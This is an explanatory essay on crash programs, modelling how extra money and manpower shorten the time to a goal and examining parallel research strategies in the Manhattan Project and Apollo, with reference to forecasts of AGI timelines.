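# Crash programs and how far money and manpower shorten the time to a goal

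## What a crash program is and how to tell whether it saved time

A crash program is a project whose sponsor spends more, and less efficiently, to finish sooner. The word goes back to the "crash dive" of 1920s submarines, in which the crew submerged quickly by skipping or shortening the normal procedure. American military laboratories had adopted it by late 1940, when the Army Signal Corps built eighteen radar sets on a "crash" basis, outside the normal procurement channels. By 1944 the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a wartime US agency, had a formal category of "crash procurement" for small batches of equipment that troops needed months before a production line could deliver it. People now use the label for much larger programs, including the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945; Apollo, which landed astronauts on the moon in 1969; and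 Operation Warp Speed, the American push for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

A crash program is hurried as well as large. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of American GDP at their peaks, according to *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020). The paper is about whether a government might one day mount a similar effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. It contrasts the two programs with big science projects that nobody was in a hurry to finish. LIGO, a detector of gravitational waves, cost less than $33 million a year over 19 years of development. The ITER fusion reactor was to cost just under $2 billion a year for 12 years, but several countries split the bill and none of them was racing a rival.

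### How effort turns into time

Effort per year, calendar time and total cost are easy to confuse. Effort is the researchers, money or computing power that a sponsor applies to the goal each year, and total cost is effort multiplied by time. A sponsor who doubled the effort and finished in half the time would therefore pay no more in total. Normally the time falls by less than half, so the total cost rises. Part of the extra money goes to parallel approaches, which are rival solutions to one problem that teams pursue at the same time. The sponsor will discard most of them. Another part pays two groups to find out the same thing. The reduction in calendar time that the extra effort achieves is called compression.

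A simple formula ties these quantities together:

T = K / E^λ

T is the time to the goal, E is effort per year and K is the size of the task. Raising E to the power λ (lambda), the effort exponent, gives the speed of progress. Doubling effort doubles the speed if λ = 1, but extra effort has no effect if λ = 0.

Suppose a project needs ten years at its normal effort. If that effort counts as 1, K is 10. Now suppose the project gets ten times that effort.

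| Effort exponent λ | Time at ten times the effort | Years saved | Total cost, against normal pace | Effort needed to halve the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 9 | the same | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.8 years | 8.2 | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 years | 6.8 | 3.2 times | 4 times |
| 0.25 | 5.6 years | 4.4 | 5.6 times | 16 times |
| 0 | 10 years | 0 | 10 times | impossible |

The time and cost columns show the same digits only because the example uses ten years and ten times the effort. Even with the pessimistic exponent of 0.25, the schedule is more than four years shorter. The cost changes most between the rows. Halving the time costs 26% more in total at λ = 0.75 and eight times as much at λ = 0.25. Studies of industrial projects often report a time-cost elasticity, the percentage by which total cost rises when a project is finished one percent sooner, which can be computed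 from λ and vice versa.

The formula is a special case of an equation that economists use for research in general. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β), where A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research going on, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. Economists call λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter because it falls below 1 when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β reflects how ideas get harder to find as a field advances. If R stays constant, A^β rises by βδR^λ every year, so the time needed to get from a starting level A₀ to a goal level A₁ is (A₁^β − A₀^β)/(βδR^λ). This is T = K / E^λ, with R as E and K = (A₁^β − A₀^β)/(βδ). Ideas becoming harder to find therefore increases K but doesn't change the exponent on effort. A surge shortens the schedule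 by the same percentage in a mature field as in a young one with the same λ, but the mature field's schedule is longer to begin with.

Published models use different values of λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for technological progress across the whole economy. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast an AI company can safely go, uses an exponent of 0.5 on computing power, so a company must quadruple its research computing to double its research speed. Both numbers are model inputs, and neither was estimated from an observed surge.

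The formula also holds λ fixed, although at some point extra researchers have almost nothing useful to do and must wait for experiments that can only run one after another, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out. An exponent that fits a doubling of effort may be far too high for a hundredfold increase. The formula also assumes constant effort from the first day, but no real program starts at full strength. The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, nearly two years after the formal start, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026). Using peak effort in the formula therefore overstates the resources the program had.

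### Why a fast finish proves little

Solving the formula for λ gives the effort exponent of a past program: λ = log(T₀/T₁) / log(E₁/E₀). T₁ and E₁ are the time and effort of the program as it ran. T₀ and E₀ are the time and effort the same project would have taken at its normal pace, which nobody observed. Suppose a program took three years at ten times normal effort. The value of λ then depends on how long the project would have taken at normal effort. If it would have taken four years, λ is about 0.12 and the money was nearly wasted. If it would have taken ten years, λ is 0.52, and if twenty, λ is 0.82.

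An example from Levin and Maas shows how much depends on the time the work would have taken without a crash program. They have in mind, very roughly, a project with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing ones, which shortens a path of a decade or more to about 3.5 years, as they believe the Manhattan Project did, or to at most eight, as with Apollo. Taking the decade, which is itself a guess, as exactly ten years, the 3.5-year case implies a λ of 0.46 at ten times the effort and 0.23 at a hundred times, and the eight-year case implies less than 0.1.

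It is hard to reconstruct how a crash program would have gone at a normal pace. On a similar question, the historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014) that history is a chaotic system, so one cannot change a single variable and then claim to know the outcome. The political scientist Jacques Hymans is more permissive in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, but he accepts a counterfactual only if it needs a "minimal rewrite" of events. His example is the claim that Iraq would have had a bomb within ten years if the 1991 Gulf War had not interrupted it. Giving Iraq those ten years means removing the invasion of Kuwait, which came from the same ruler's needs and personality as the bomb project did. A Manhattan Project at normal pace has the same problem, because removing the hurry more or less removes the war and the fear of a German bomb that started the work.

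Sponsors also choose when to launch a surge. If they wait until the goal is near, K is small and the program will finish quickly whatever λ is. Levin and Maas think that if the United States had spent 4% or 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, there would probably still have been no bomb by 1935, because nobody could yet have divided the problem into pieces such as isotope separation and metallurgy and handed them to engineers. Physicists did not discover fission until the end of 1938. By August 1942, when the Manhattan Project formally began, the problem could be divided this way. Popp and colleagues count roughly three years of intensive research in American and British universities and firms before that date. So the bomb took three years from the project's formal start or six from the start of that research, and the surge covers only the second half of the six.

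However, small groups did that early research largely on their own initiative, and Popp and colleagues think a well-funded program could have done it much faster. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Britain, seem to have written their memorandum on the feasibility of a bomb in a few days in the spring of 1940. Money may therefore be able to buy some readiness, at least once the key discovery has been made.

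People talk less about the crash programs that disappointed them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein reports finding calls for "a new Manhattan Project" almost every week, for cancer, thorium reactors and even nutritional supplements. Hardly anyone calls for a new War on Cancer, the American campaign of the 1970s, because cancer still kills so many people. Wellerstein thinks it may be unfair to judge the campaign a failure. The energy research programs that followed the 1970s oil crises also have a poor reputation compared with the Manhattan Project and Apollo, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In *Technology policy and global warming*, Mowery, Nelson and Martin regard those two programs as misleading models for climate technology.

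Levin and Maas make this mistake themselves. They think it would be surprising if AGI never reached a point where a large engineering push could achieve it, because the most comparable precedents all did: the Manhattan Project, Apollo, LIGO, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider. All five projects worked. The Strategic Computing Initiative, arguably the closest precedent, appears in a footnote as a case of misjudged readiness. DARPA, the American defense research agency, spent about $100 million a year on it from 1983 to 1993 in pursuit of something like AGI.

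### Comparisons that help

The evidence is better when a second project pursued the same goal with a different amount of effort. For the Manhattan Project, the obvious comparison is Germany's wartime uranium project. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion and the German project about 10 million marks. Popp and colleagues estimate that two billion marks weighed about as heavily on the German economy as two billion dollars did on the American one, so by that measure Germany made about one two-hundredth of the effort. It ended the war without even a preliminary stage of a bomb. But we can learn almost nothing about λ from this comparison, because Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany never started a bomb program. Its physicists had not worked out how a bomb would function, and nobody had asked them to. Any λ above zero would produce this difference between a country that tried to build a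 bomb and one that didn't.

Later attempts at the same goal are more informative. Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* measures the time from each government's decision to pursue a bomb to its first successful test. The United States took three years, the Soviet Union four, Britain and France six each, and China nine. Suppose, for illustration, that Britain put in a tenth of the American effort per year. Taking six years instead of three would then give a λ of 0.30. But Britain started in 1946, when everyone knew that a bomb was possible, so its task was smaller than the American one had been. The full task would have taken Britain more than six years, and λ would be above 0.30. A slower, later project therefore gives a lower bound on λ, provided that the two projects were about equally well run. The Soviet figure gives a weaker bound, since Soviet spies had deeply penetrated the Manhattan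 Project.

Comparisons between countries pick up differences in management as well as in effort, and the two are hard to separate. Hymans's list of seventeen dedicated bomb projects is useful because it includes failures. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began from 1970 on, only three had succeeded when he wrote, after about seventeen years on average, although the technology had become better known. He concedes that such data are "hardly unimpeachable", though other lists show the same trend. Money does not explain the difference well. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium, and the countries that failed had, on average, higher incomes per head at the start than those that succeeded. Hymans blames political leaders who interfered with their scientists. After invading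 Kuwait, Iraq launched what it called a "crash program" to make one bomb within months from uranium that France and Russia had supplied years earlier, but it got almost nowhere.

A schedule drawn up before the crash program began comes closest to showing how long the work would otherwise have taken, provided that it assumes normal effort. A schedule for the crash program itself doesn't show this. China tested its first bomb three years ahead of its own target date, which Hymans credits to General Nie Rongzhen, who let his experts make the technical decisions. Because the target already assumed a determined national effort, beating it shows the effect of management. Early plans can also be badly wrong. Vannevar Bush, who brought the U.S. bomb project to President Roosevelt, guessed that it would cost $400 million, a fifth of the final bill. A planner who misses the cost by that much could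 easily miss the date by several years, which is often as large as the time saving being measured.

The effort exponent matters for forecasts of AGI because spending on AI has surged. If progress depends mainly on effort, the surge brings AGI nearer. At λ = 0.75, one year at ten times the effort achieves as much as 5.6 ordinary years. If progress depends mainly on serial steps, which cannot start until others finish or which take a fixed time however many people work on them, the extra spending saves little time. In a 2021 model by Tom Davidson, which Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains, the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if effort is measured in calendar years and 15% if it is measured by growth in the computing power used to train AI systems.

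## Running rival approaches side by side: the Manhattan Project

A sponsor who does not know which approach to a problem will work can try the candidates one after another or fund several at once. Funding several at once is faster but costs more, because a sponsor who tries them in turn can stop at the first success. Writers on parallel approaches have used the Manhattan Project as their standard example since the 1950s.

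### Many tries, one success

Suppose that each try has the same probability p of success, that the result of one try tells us nothing about the others, and that a single success is enough. All N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each independent try has a 5% chance of success, ten tries give a 40% chance of at least one success, and 59 tries give a 95% chance. Making all 59 tries in one year gives the same chance as making one a year for 59 years, but the expected wait and the expected cost are very different.

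The economist F. M. Scherer worked out both. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, assumed that every try costs $1,000 and takes one period, and that the work stops after the first period that brings a success. For 60 tries at p = 0.05, his formulas give these figures:

| Tries per period | Expected time until success or the end of the list | Expected cost |
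|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.1 periods | $19,100 |
| 10 | 2.4 periods | $23,800 |
| 30 | 1.2 periods | $36,400 |
| 60 | 1 period | $60,000 |

Going from one try per period to ten makes the project eight times faster, which gives an effort exponent λ of 0.90 in the formula T = K / E^λ. Going from ten to sixty makes it only 2.4 times faster, an exponent of 0.48. The exponent falls because several simultaneous tries will often succeed, and the sponsor needs only one success. More tries cannot bring the time below one period, because each try takes that long.

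The result also depends heavily on p. If each try had an even chance of working, running them one at a time would take two periods on average, and running ten at once would save just under one period, an exponent of only 0.30. Ten times the money therefore saves a lot of time when each approach is unlikely to work, but not much when the first one will probably work.

Scherer then calculated that the cheapest way to spread 60 tries over six periods was 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, which holds most of the tries back in case an early one succeeds. This improved on running ten per period by only 3.3%, so the exact schedule matters little. He worried more about the assumption that tries are independent. When one organization runs all the approaches, its senior people tend to steer them in similar directions, as he thought the Air Force's early attachment to one kind of heat shield for missile warheads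 showed. Approaches that share an assumption can all fail together, and the formula then overstates the chance of success.

The more success is worth per year, the more tries a sponsor should run at once. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, computed the most profitable plans for a search in which each $1,000 try has a 1% chance and success brings $25,000 a year. If all tries must run in the first year, the best plan is 108 tries, which gives a 66% chance of success. If a second year is allowed, the best plan is 174 tries, which gives an 83% chance but raises the expected time from 1 year to 1.42. The second year improves profits a good deal, while a third or fourth hardly improves them at all.

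### When haste is free, and when it isn't

In 1961 Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, published a small example that Scherer retells. An air force wants a new fighter and has several possible designs. Building and flying a prototype of any one takes 20 months and $10 million. The flight tests show whether the design is good or poor. A good design takes another 20 months and $50 million to finish, and a poor one takes another 50 months and $100 million. Each design has a 0.4 chance of being good.

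With a single prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million and the expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months. With two prototypes, the chance that both turn out poor is only 0.6² = 36%. The table extends these calculations and adds the option of building prototypes one after another.

| Strategy | Expected time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 58 months | $90 million |
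| Two at once | 50.8 months | $88 million |
| Three at once | 46.5 months | $90.8 million |
| Five at once | 42.3 months | $103.9 million |
| Up to three, one after another | 65.7 months | $80.4 million |

Building two prototypes instead of one saves both time and money on average. The second prototype costs $10 million but saves an average of $12 million, because it raises the chance of having a good design to finish. A third saves more time but raises the total cost, since it costs $10 million and saves only $7.2 million. Nelson assumed that a month's delay costs $1 million, and on that assumption three prototypes are best.

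Scherer objected that Nelson had left out the patient sponsor, who builds one prototype, abandons it if it is poor and builds another. Doing this up to three times costs $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel strategies, but takes 65.7 months. Building two prototypes at once saves about 15 months for an extra $7.6 million, or about half a million dollars per month saved. Speed seemed to add no cost only because Nelson compared parallel development with a sponsor who commits to one design however badly it tests. The implied effort exponent is 0.74 for the move from the patient strategy to two prototypes at once and 0.52 for the move from two to five.

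General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted at an informal meeting in the early 1960s that the quickest way to develop something was also the cheapest. Scherer took him to be thinking of overhead, the monthly cost of staff and facilities that continues until a project ends. More money can certainly make a badly understaffed project both faster and cheaper overall. Scherer replied that this holds only up to a point, after which each further month saved costs more than the one before. He had conceded in 1966 that rival teams might also spur one another on or share ideas, so that some haste would pay for itself, and that there was little evidence on how strong these effects were. Schriever's experience fits fairly well with the part of Nelson's example where saving time added no cost, since his program also ran parallel trials.

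Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended parallel projects most strongly when the sponsor wants a large technical advance, nobody can tell which alternative is best, and a prototype is cheap compared with the whole system. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, reports that the RAND economists saw little benefit beyond three or four parallel trials. The Manhattan Project met the first two of Nelson's conditions but not the third, because its managers built rival processes at full industrial scale.

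### What physicists knew by 1942

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium nuclei break into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons strike them. The break releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. The news reached American physicists in January 1939. By March 1940, according to the official history *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), groups at Columbia University and the University of Minnesota had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, a light form that makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium. A bomb needs a reaction that runs on fast neutrons, because with slow ones the metal blows apart before much of it has reacted. Physicists needed enriched samples to find out whether uranium-235 would sustain a fast-neutron chain reaction, and they had none.

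Early in 1941 Glenn Seaborg's team at Berkeley identified plutonium, a new element that forms when uranium-238, the common kind, absorbs neutrons. By May they knew that it fissions even more readily than uranium-235. A reactor, then called a "pile", could therefore make bomb material that chemists could separate from the uranium, which looked easier than separating uranium isotopes, which differ in weight by only about one percent.

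Early estimates of when a bomb could be ready and how much uranium it would need varied widely. In May 1941 an American review panel thought a bomb was possible eventually, but certainly not before 1945. Two months later a British committee, code-named MAUD, reported that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Another American review in November put the amount at between two and 100 kilograms. When General Leslie Groves took over the Manhattan Project in the autumn of 1942, he asked the Chicago physicists how accurate their estimate of the amount needed was and learned that it might be off by a factor of ten either way. He compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

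### Five routes to bomb material

Scientists considered several ways of making the material, and their opinion of each kept changing.

| Route | 1940–41 | 1942 | 1944–45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion: lighter uranium gas passes more readily through a porous barrier | The British committee's choice | Fell back because nobody could make a good barrier; first again in a review around the end of November | Middle stage of uranium enrichment |
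| Electromagnetic separation: a magnet bends the paths of lighter atoms more | Far too slow: one machine would have needed 27,000 years for a gram | Clear favorite by the autumn; reviewers then doubted that it could make enough | Final stage of enrichment |
| Centrifuge: spinning drives heavier gas outward | Many scientists' best hope, with much of the early money | Managers dropped it in November | None |
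| Thermal diffusion: lighter uranium gathers near a hot wall | Officials saw no point in pursuing it; a Navy laboratory carried on | Outside the project | Joined in mid-1944 as the first stage |
| Plutonium from a uranium pile | The British committee dismissed it | First chain reaction on December 2 | Material for the Nagasaki bomb |

In May 1942 the scientists in charge compared gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation, the centrifuge and the pile. They couldn't identify a leading method, according to the Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*, and recommended pushing all four toward full production. Scherer puts the expected cost at about $100 million per method.

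James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's leaders, had given the reason a few days earlier in a letter that Lenfle quotes. The methods looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays could easily put six months or a year between them, so anyone who discarded some of them now might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Suppose, in line with Conant's estimate, that each route will deliver at a random moment within a one-year window. A single route delivers after six months on average, and the fastest of four after 2.4 months, so the three extra routes save less than four months. With a three-year window, they would save almost eleven.

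Rival routes mattered more as insurance, because any of them might have failed altogether. If each had an even chance of working in time, pursuing four routes instead of one would have raised the chance of a bomb from 50% to 94%. DuPont, the chemical company that Groves wanted to build the plutonium plant, thought that mass production could be achieved by 1945 at best, and that even this was unlikely. More routes would not have helped if a bomb had needed ten times as much material as estimated, because every plant would have been too small.

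By November 1942 the centrifuge was clearly behind. Severe vibration kept breaking parts of the model machine. According to the Nuclear Museum, Conant called the centrifuge the "weakest horse", and its supporters fought a long and bitter campaign to save it. The physics was sound, however, and Scherer notes that poorer countries later preferred the centrifuge, after engineers had learned to build better machines. The managers were right that it would not be ready in time for them.

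They took the remaining routes to full scale without pilot plants. Lenfle quotes Groves's rule for such cases, which was to build both when one method was good and another promising, because time mattered more than money. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) reproduces a passage in which Lenfle and a co-author describe telling this story to experienced project managers, who reacted with distaste to such a breach of orderly procedure.

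### Two bomb designs and the crisis of 1944

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which had to turn the material into a weapon. The laboratory's first choice was the gun design, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. A small group worked on a backup, implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it inward from all sides. A still smaller group studied a fusion bomb that nobody expected to be ready during the war. Most of the effort went into a gun for plutonium, because the laboratory expected that a gun that worked with this little-known metal would need only minor changes to work with uranium.

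Some plutonium atoms split on their own and give off neutrons. If too many split, the chain reaction starts before the gun has fully brought the two pieces of plutonium together, and the bomb fizzles. Physicists knew of the danger, but the tiny samples they had measured came from a particle accelerator. In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor, which split spontaneously at five times the earlier rate. By July, Oppenheimer and Groves had accepted that the plutonium gun would never work. The project was about to produce plutonium it could not use in a gun, and its uranium plants were so far behind schedule that it had no uranium to use instead.

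Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion within two weeks. The small backup group had already produced important results, some of them from the mathematician John von Neumann in the autumn of 1943. Some people still doubted that anyone could make the core collapse evenly enough. The laboratory probably fixed the design at the end of February 1945, and the test bomb exploded on July 16 with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT.

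Without the backup group, implosion research would have started from nothing in July 1944. The group had been working for a little over a year by then, so it saved at most about that much time, and probably less, since a whole laboratory can redo a small group's work faster than the group did it. The group was still well worth the money, because a few people's salaries protected the plutonium route, on which the government had spent far more.

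The formula for independent tries doesn't describe how the uranium side recovered. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested that thermal diffusion, which officials had passed over in 1940, could enrich uranium slightly and feed it to the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. By April 1945 the engineers had found that the best sequence was thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. Lenfle thinks that combining the processes very probably saved the uranium route. This was possible only because all three produced uranium, enriched to different degrees, so one plant's output could be another's raw material. The gun and implosion designs couldn't be combined this way, so Oppenheimer could only move people from one to the other.

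Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, list better information and open options among the benefits of pursuing several approaches at once, besides the hedge against failure. In the summer of 1944, for example, the Manhattan Project's managers could change course only because they had kept several lines of work going or could borrow one from the Navy.

### What it cost

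The first estimate of the project's cost was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service. When President Roosevelt gave final approval in December 1942, the plan called for $500 million. The project cost about $2.2 billion through 1946, fifteen times the first estimate. Some of the increase came from the early planners not knowing what the plants would involve, and the rest from the decision to build several routes at full scale, which they had not expected to need. In its peak year the project took 1% of federal spending, less than half the share Apollo later took.

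Gosling describes a change in early 1942 from too little money and no deadline to plenty of money and too little time. But money could not buy steel or workers that other wartime programs had already claimed. Conant counted the award of AAA priority for materials and manpower among the project's turning points, according to the Nuclear Museum's *James B. Conant’s Interview*. A crash program in a fully employed economy needs both a budget and the right to take resources from others.

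### How much time it saved

The uranium and plutonium routes finished almost together. The plutonium bomb was tested on July 16, 1945, and an untested gun-type uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, three days before a plutonium bomb fell on Nagasaki. Dropping either route would have delayed the first nuclear explosion by three weeks at most, if the other had kept to the same schedule. Moving the dropped route's engineers and materials to the other might even have sped it up. Nobody could have known this in 1942, and in July 1944 both routes looked close to failure. Still, much of the money spent on the second route did more to protect against failure and supply extra bombs than to save time.

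How much time the project as a whole saved is harder to judge, partly because people disagree about when it began. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* notes that the work changed direction sharply in late 1942, and that officials sometimes preferred to stress its continuity with the earlier research because work driven by fear of a Nazi bomb was easier to defend than the later stages.

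Other countries' programs offer some help. The table dates each program, as Hymans does, from the decision to build a bomb.

| Country | Decision to build | Effort | Knowledge it could borrow | First test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | $2.2 billion | British theoretical work | 1945 |
| Germany | Never | About 10 million marks of research | Little | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | Small during most of the war, then a national priority | Spies' reports from inside the Manhattan Project | 1949 |
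| Britain | 1946 | Too stretched in wartime; its own program afterward | Its scientists had worked at every Manhattan Project site | 1952 |
| France | 1954 | Research until the German occupation of 1940, then a peacetime program | Published American accounts and the proof that bombs worked | 1960 |

Germany never tried to build a bomb, so its nuclear program does not help measure how much money and manpower sped up the American one. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the German program never left the laboratory and had failed by mid-1942. The Americans moved to full-scale production at almost exactly that time. German scientists had discovered fission and begun research early, so the knowledge available in 1939 was not enough on its own to produce a bomb.

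The later programs are better evidence, although all of them started with borrowed knowledge. Some of it came from the Smyth report, a general account of the project that the American government published just after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If Britain spent a tenth of the American effort per year, as assumed earlier, the effort exponent was at least 0.30. If the borrowed knowledge had cut Britain's task in half, the full task would have taken Britain twelve years, and the exponent would be 0.60. The American surge would then have saved nine years compared with a program at a tenth of the effort. If the knowledge had been worthless, the surge would have saved three. Neither the tenth nor the half was measured. Britain was also recovering from a war, and a country at peace may organize its scientists less well than one that fears defeat.

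Lenfle, a management scholar, thinks that managers with more time would probably have done fundamental research first, and that the bomb would then have come years later. That is plausible, but a peacetime government might well have waited much longer to spend money on this scale. If so, the political will that the war created saved more time than the rival approaches did.

Some of the work could not go faster however much Groves spent on it. Los Alamos could not discover that the plutonium gun would fail until a reactor had produced enough plutonium to test, sixteen months after the first chain reaction. Hiring more physicists at Los Alamos in 1943 would not have brought the sample sooner. Lenfle quotes Henry Smyth, who wrote the 1945 report and observed that many items on the Chicago laboratory's 1943 research list were whole fields that scientists might study for years, rather than problems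 that a small team could solve in a few months. The physicists had to pick out the few questions whose answers the engineers needed at once.

Because the project skipped pilot plants, its engineers had to learn at full scale what they could have learned earlier and more cheaply in a pilot plant. Gosling reports repeated shutdowns and constant troubleshooting in the production plants. By the spring of 1944, the project had missed all of its original delivery schedules for bomb material.

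Forecasts of the finishing date slipped in a similar way. In July 1941 the British committee estimated two years, which meant 1943. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the government's wartime research, told Roosevelt that a bomb was possible in 1944. In December 1942, with the plants approved, he expected one in the first half of 1945 and thought an earlier date unlikely. Spending then grew to more than four times the amount in that plan, and the first bomb exploded two weeks after the end of the period he had forecast.

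## Spending heavily on an engineering goal: Apollo

On May 25, 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the moon before the end of the decade. NASA, the American civilian space agency, was two and a half years old, and its astronauts had spent a total of 15 minutes in space. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, a little over eight years later. NASA already understood the physics it needed, whereas the builders of the atomic bomb hadn't known which method of producing fissile material would work. According to Logsdon's *Project Apollo*, a history of the program's main decisions, a working group under George Low, a NASA manager, had concluded in February 1961 that a landing needed no invention or breakthrough. The remaining work was design, manufacturing and testing on an enormous scale.

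Low's group thought a landing was possible between 1968 and 1971 for $7 billion. Taken at face value, this estimate means that the surge in spending saved almost no time, since the actual landing fell inside that window and cost far more. But nobody had agreed to pay the $7 billion. President Eisenhower had removed Apollo from his last budget, and in March 1961 Kennedy declined to restore the money for the spacecraft. He changed his mind after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on April 12. Without Gagarin's flight, the landing might have come many years later or not at all.

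### The budget

Congress gave NASA 89% more for fiscal year 1962 than for the year before. In *A new accounting for Apollo*, Dreier used NASA's budget submissions to reconstruct the program's annual spending. The totals below also include overhead and the tracking network.

| Fiscal year | New facilities | Rockets | Spacecraft | Development support and operations | Total ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
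| 1961 | 53 | 175 | 0 | 0.3 | 299 |
| 1962 | 252 | 386 | 83 | 28 | 881 |
| 1963 | 561 | 758 | 364 | 136 | 2,001 |
| 1964 | 638 | 1,263 | 877 | 140 | 3,173 |
| 1965 | 215 | 1,434 | 1,010 | 171 | 3,197 |
| 1966 | 29 | 1,543 | 1,201 | 197 | 3,334 |
| 1967 | 45 | 1,374 | 1,275 | 274 | 3,375 |
| 1968 | 21 | 976 | 1,035 | 546 | 3,005 |
| 1969 | 0 | 578 | 913 | 534 | 2,454 |

Spending grew tenfold in three years. Construction spending peaked in 1964, rocket spending in 1966, spacecraft spending in 1967 and operations spending in 1968, roughly the order in which the program needed them. Development spending as a whole peaked in 1966, three years before the landing. The usual total, $19.4 billion in the dollars of the time, leaves out most of the cost of buildings and overhead. Dreier's fuller count is $25.8 billion, about 84% of which NASA had committed before Apollo 11 flew.

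NASA's staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 by 1964, according to Dreier's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (2026), not counting contractors' employees, who built most of the hardware. At its peak, Apollo took 32% of all federal spending on research and development, according to *Project Apollo* (2005), an account of the program by Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager at the time.

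Funding for both Apollo and the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, according to a Congressional Research Service comparison. That is good evidence of how much of its economy the United States has been willing to spend on one technical goal, but it explains little about speed, since the bomb took three years and the moon landing eight. Apollo took longer even though it had more money per year, averaging $7 billion against $4 billion in 2008 dollars. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP is also a weak measure of the effort behind the bomb, because the Congressional Research Service dates that peak to 1946, two years after the project's workforce had peaked.

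In the same comparison, both programs responded to a perceived threat, had a single clear goal and were run by a government that was its own customer. These features help explain why Congress kept paying and how the engineers knew when they had finished. But the comparison has the same weakness as Levin and Maas's list of precedents, because it includes only programs that succeeded.

### Starting early and dividing the work

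Some of the slowest work had begun before Kennedy's speech. NASA was already developing the Saturn I rocket, whose first stage used eight H-1 engines, and the F-1, a single engine with as much thrust as all eight together. In March 1961, while still undecided about a moon landing, Kennedy approved another $114 million for rockets. By November, a two-week study could recommend the moon rocket that became the Saturn V, with five F-1 engines in its first stage. Counting Apollo's eight years from May 1961 therefore leaves out some of the development time.

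NASA could not divide up the rest of the work until it had decided how to get to the moon. Its early plans had one large spacecraft flying straight to the surface on a rocket even bigger than the Saturn V. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, argued for leaving the return ship in orbit around the moon and sending down a much lighter lander. This would also let two teams each build a simpler machine. Wernher von Braun, who led the rocket builders, changed his mind and backed the plan in June 1962, partly because no single craft would have to both land on the moon and survive re-entry.

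North American Aviation built the main spacecraft, Grumman built the lander, and Boeing, Douglas and North American each built a stage of the Saturn V. Companies can work at the same time like this only if they first agree on the interfaces, meaning the weights, dimensions and connections where one firm's product meets another's. The hardest limit for the spacecraft makers was the weight that a single Saturn V could send to the moon, which left very little margin.

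Achieving a clean division slowed the start of the program. In November 1961 the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, complained that none of the crucial hardware had got past the study phase. He then opposed Houbolt's plan, and NASA did not make its final choice until November 1962, after more than a million hours of study by its staff and contractors.

### Testing everything at once

Rocket engineers normally tested a new vehicle one stage at a time. They flew the first stage with dead weight on top and added a live second stage only after the first had worked. NASA planned six uncrewed flights of the Saturn V. George Mueller, who took over human spaceflight in September 1963, calculated that at its current pace the program might not reach the moon until 1971. He cut the six flights to three, dropped the crewed flights of the Saturn I and ordered that the first Saturn V fly with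 all its stages live and a spacecraft on top. The Air Force had already used this approach, called all-up testing, on its Minuteman missile.

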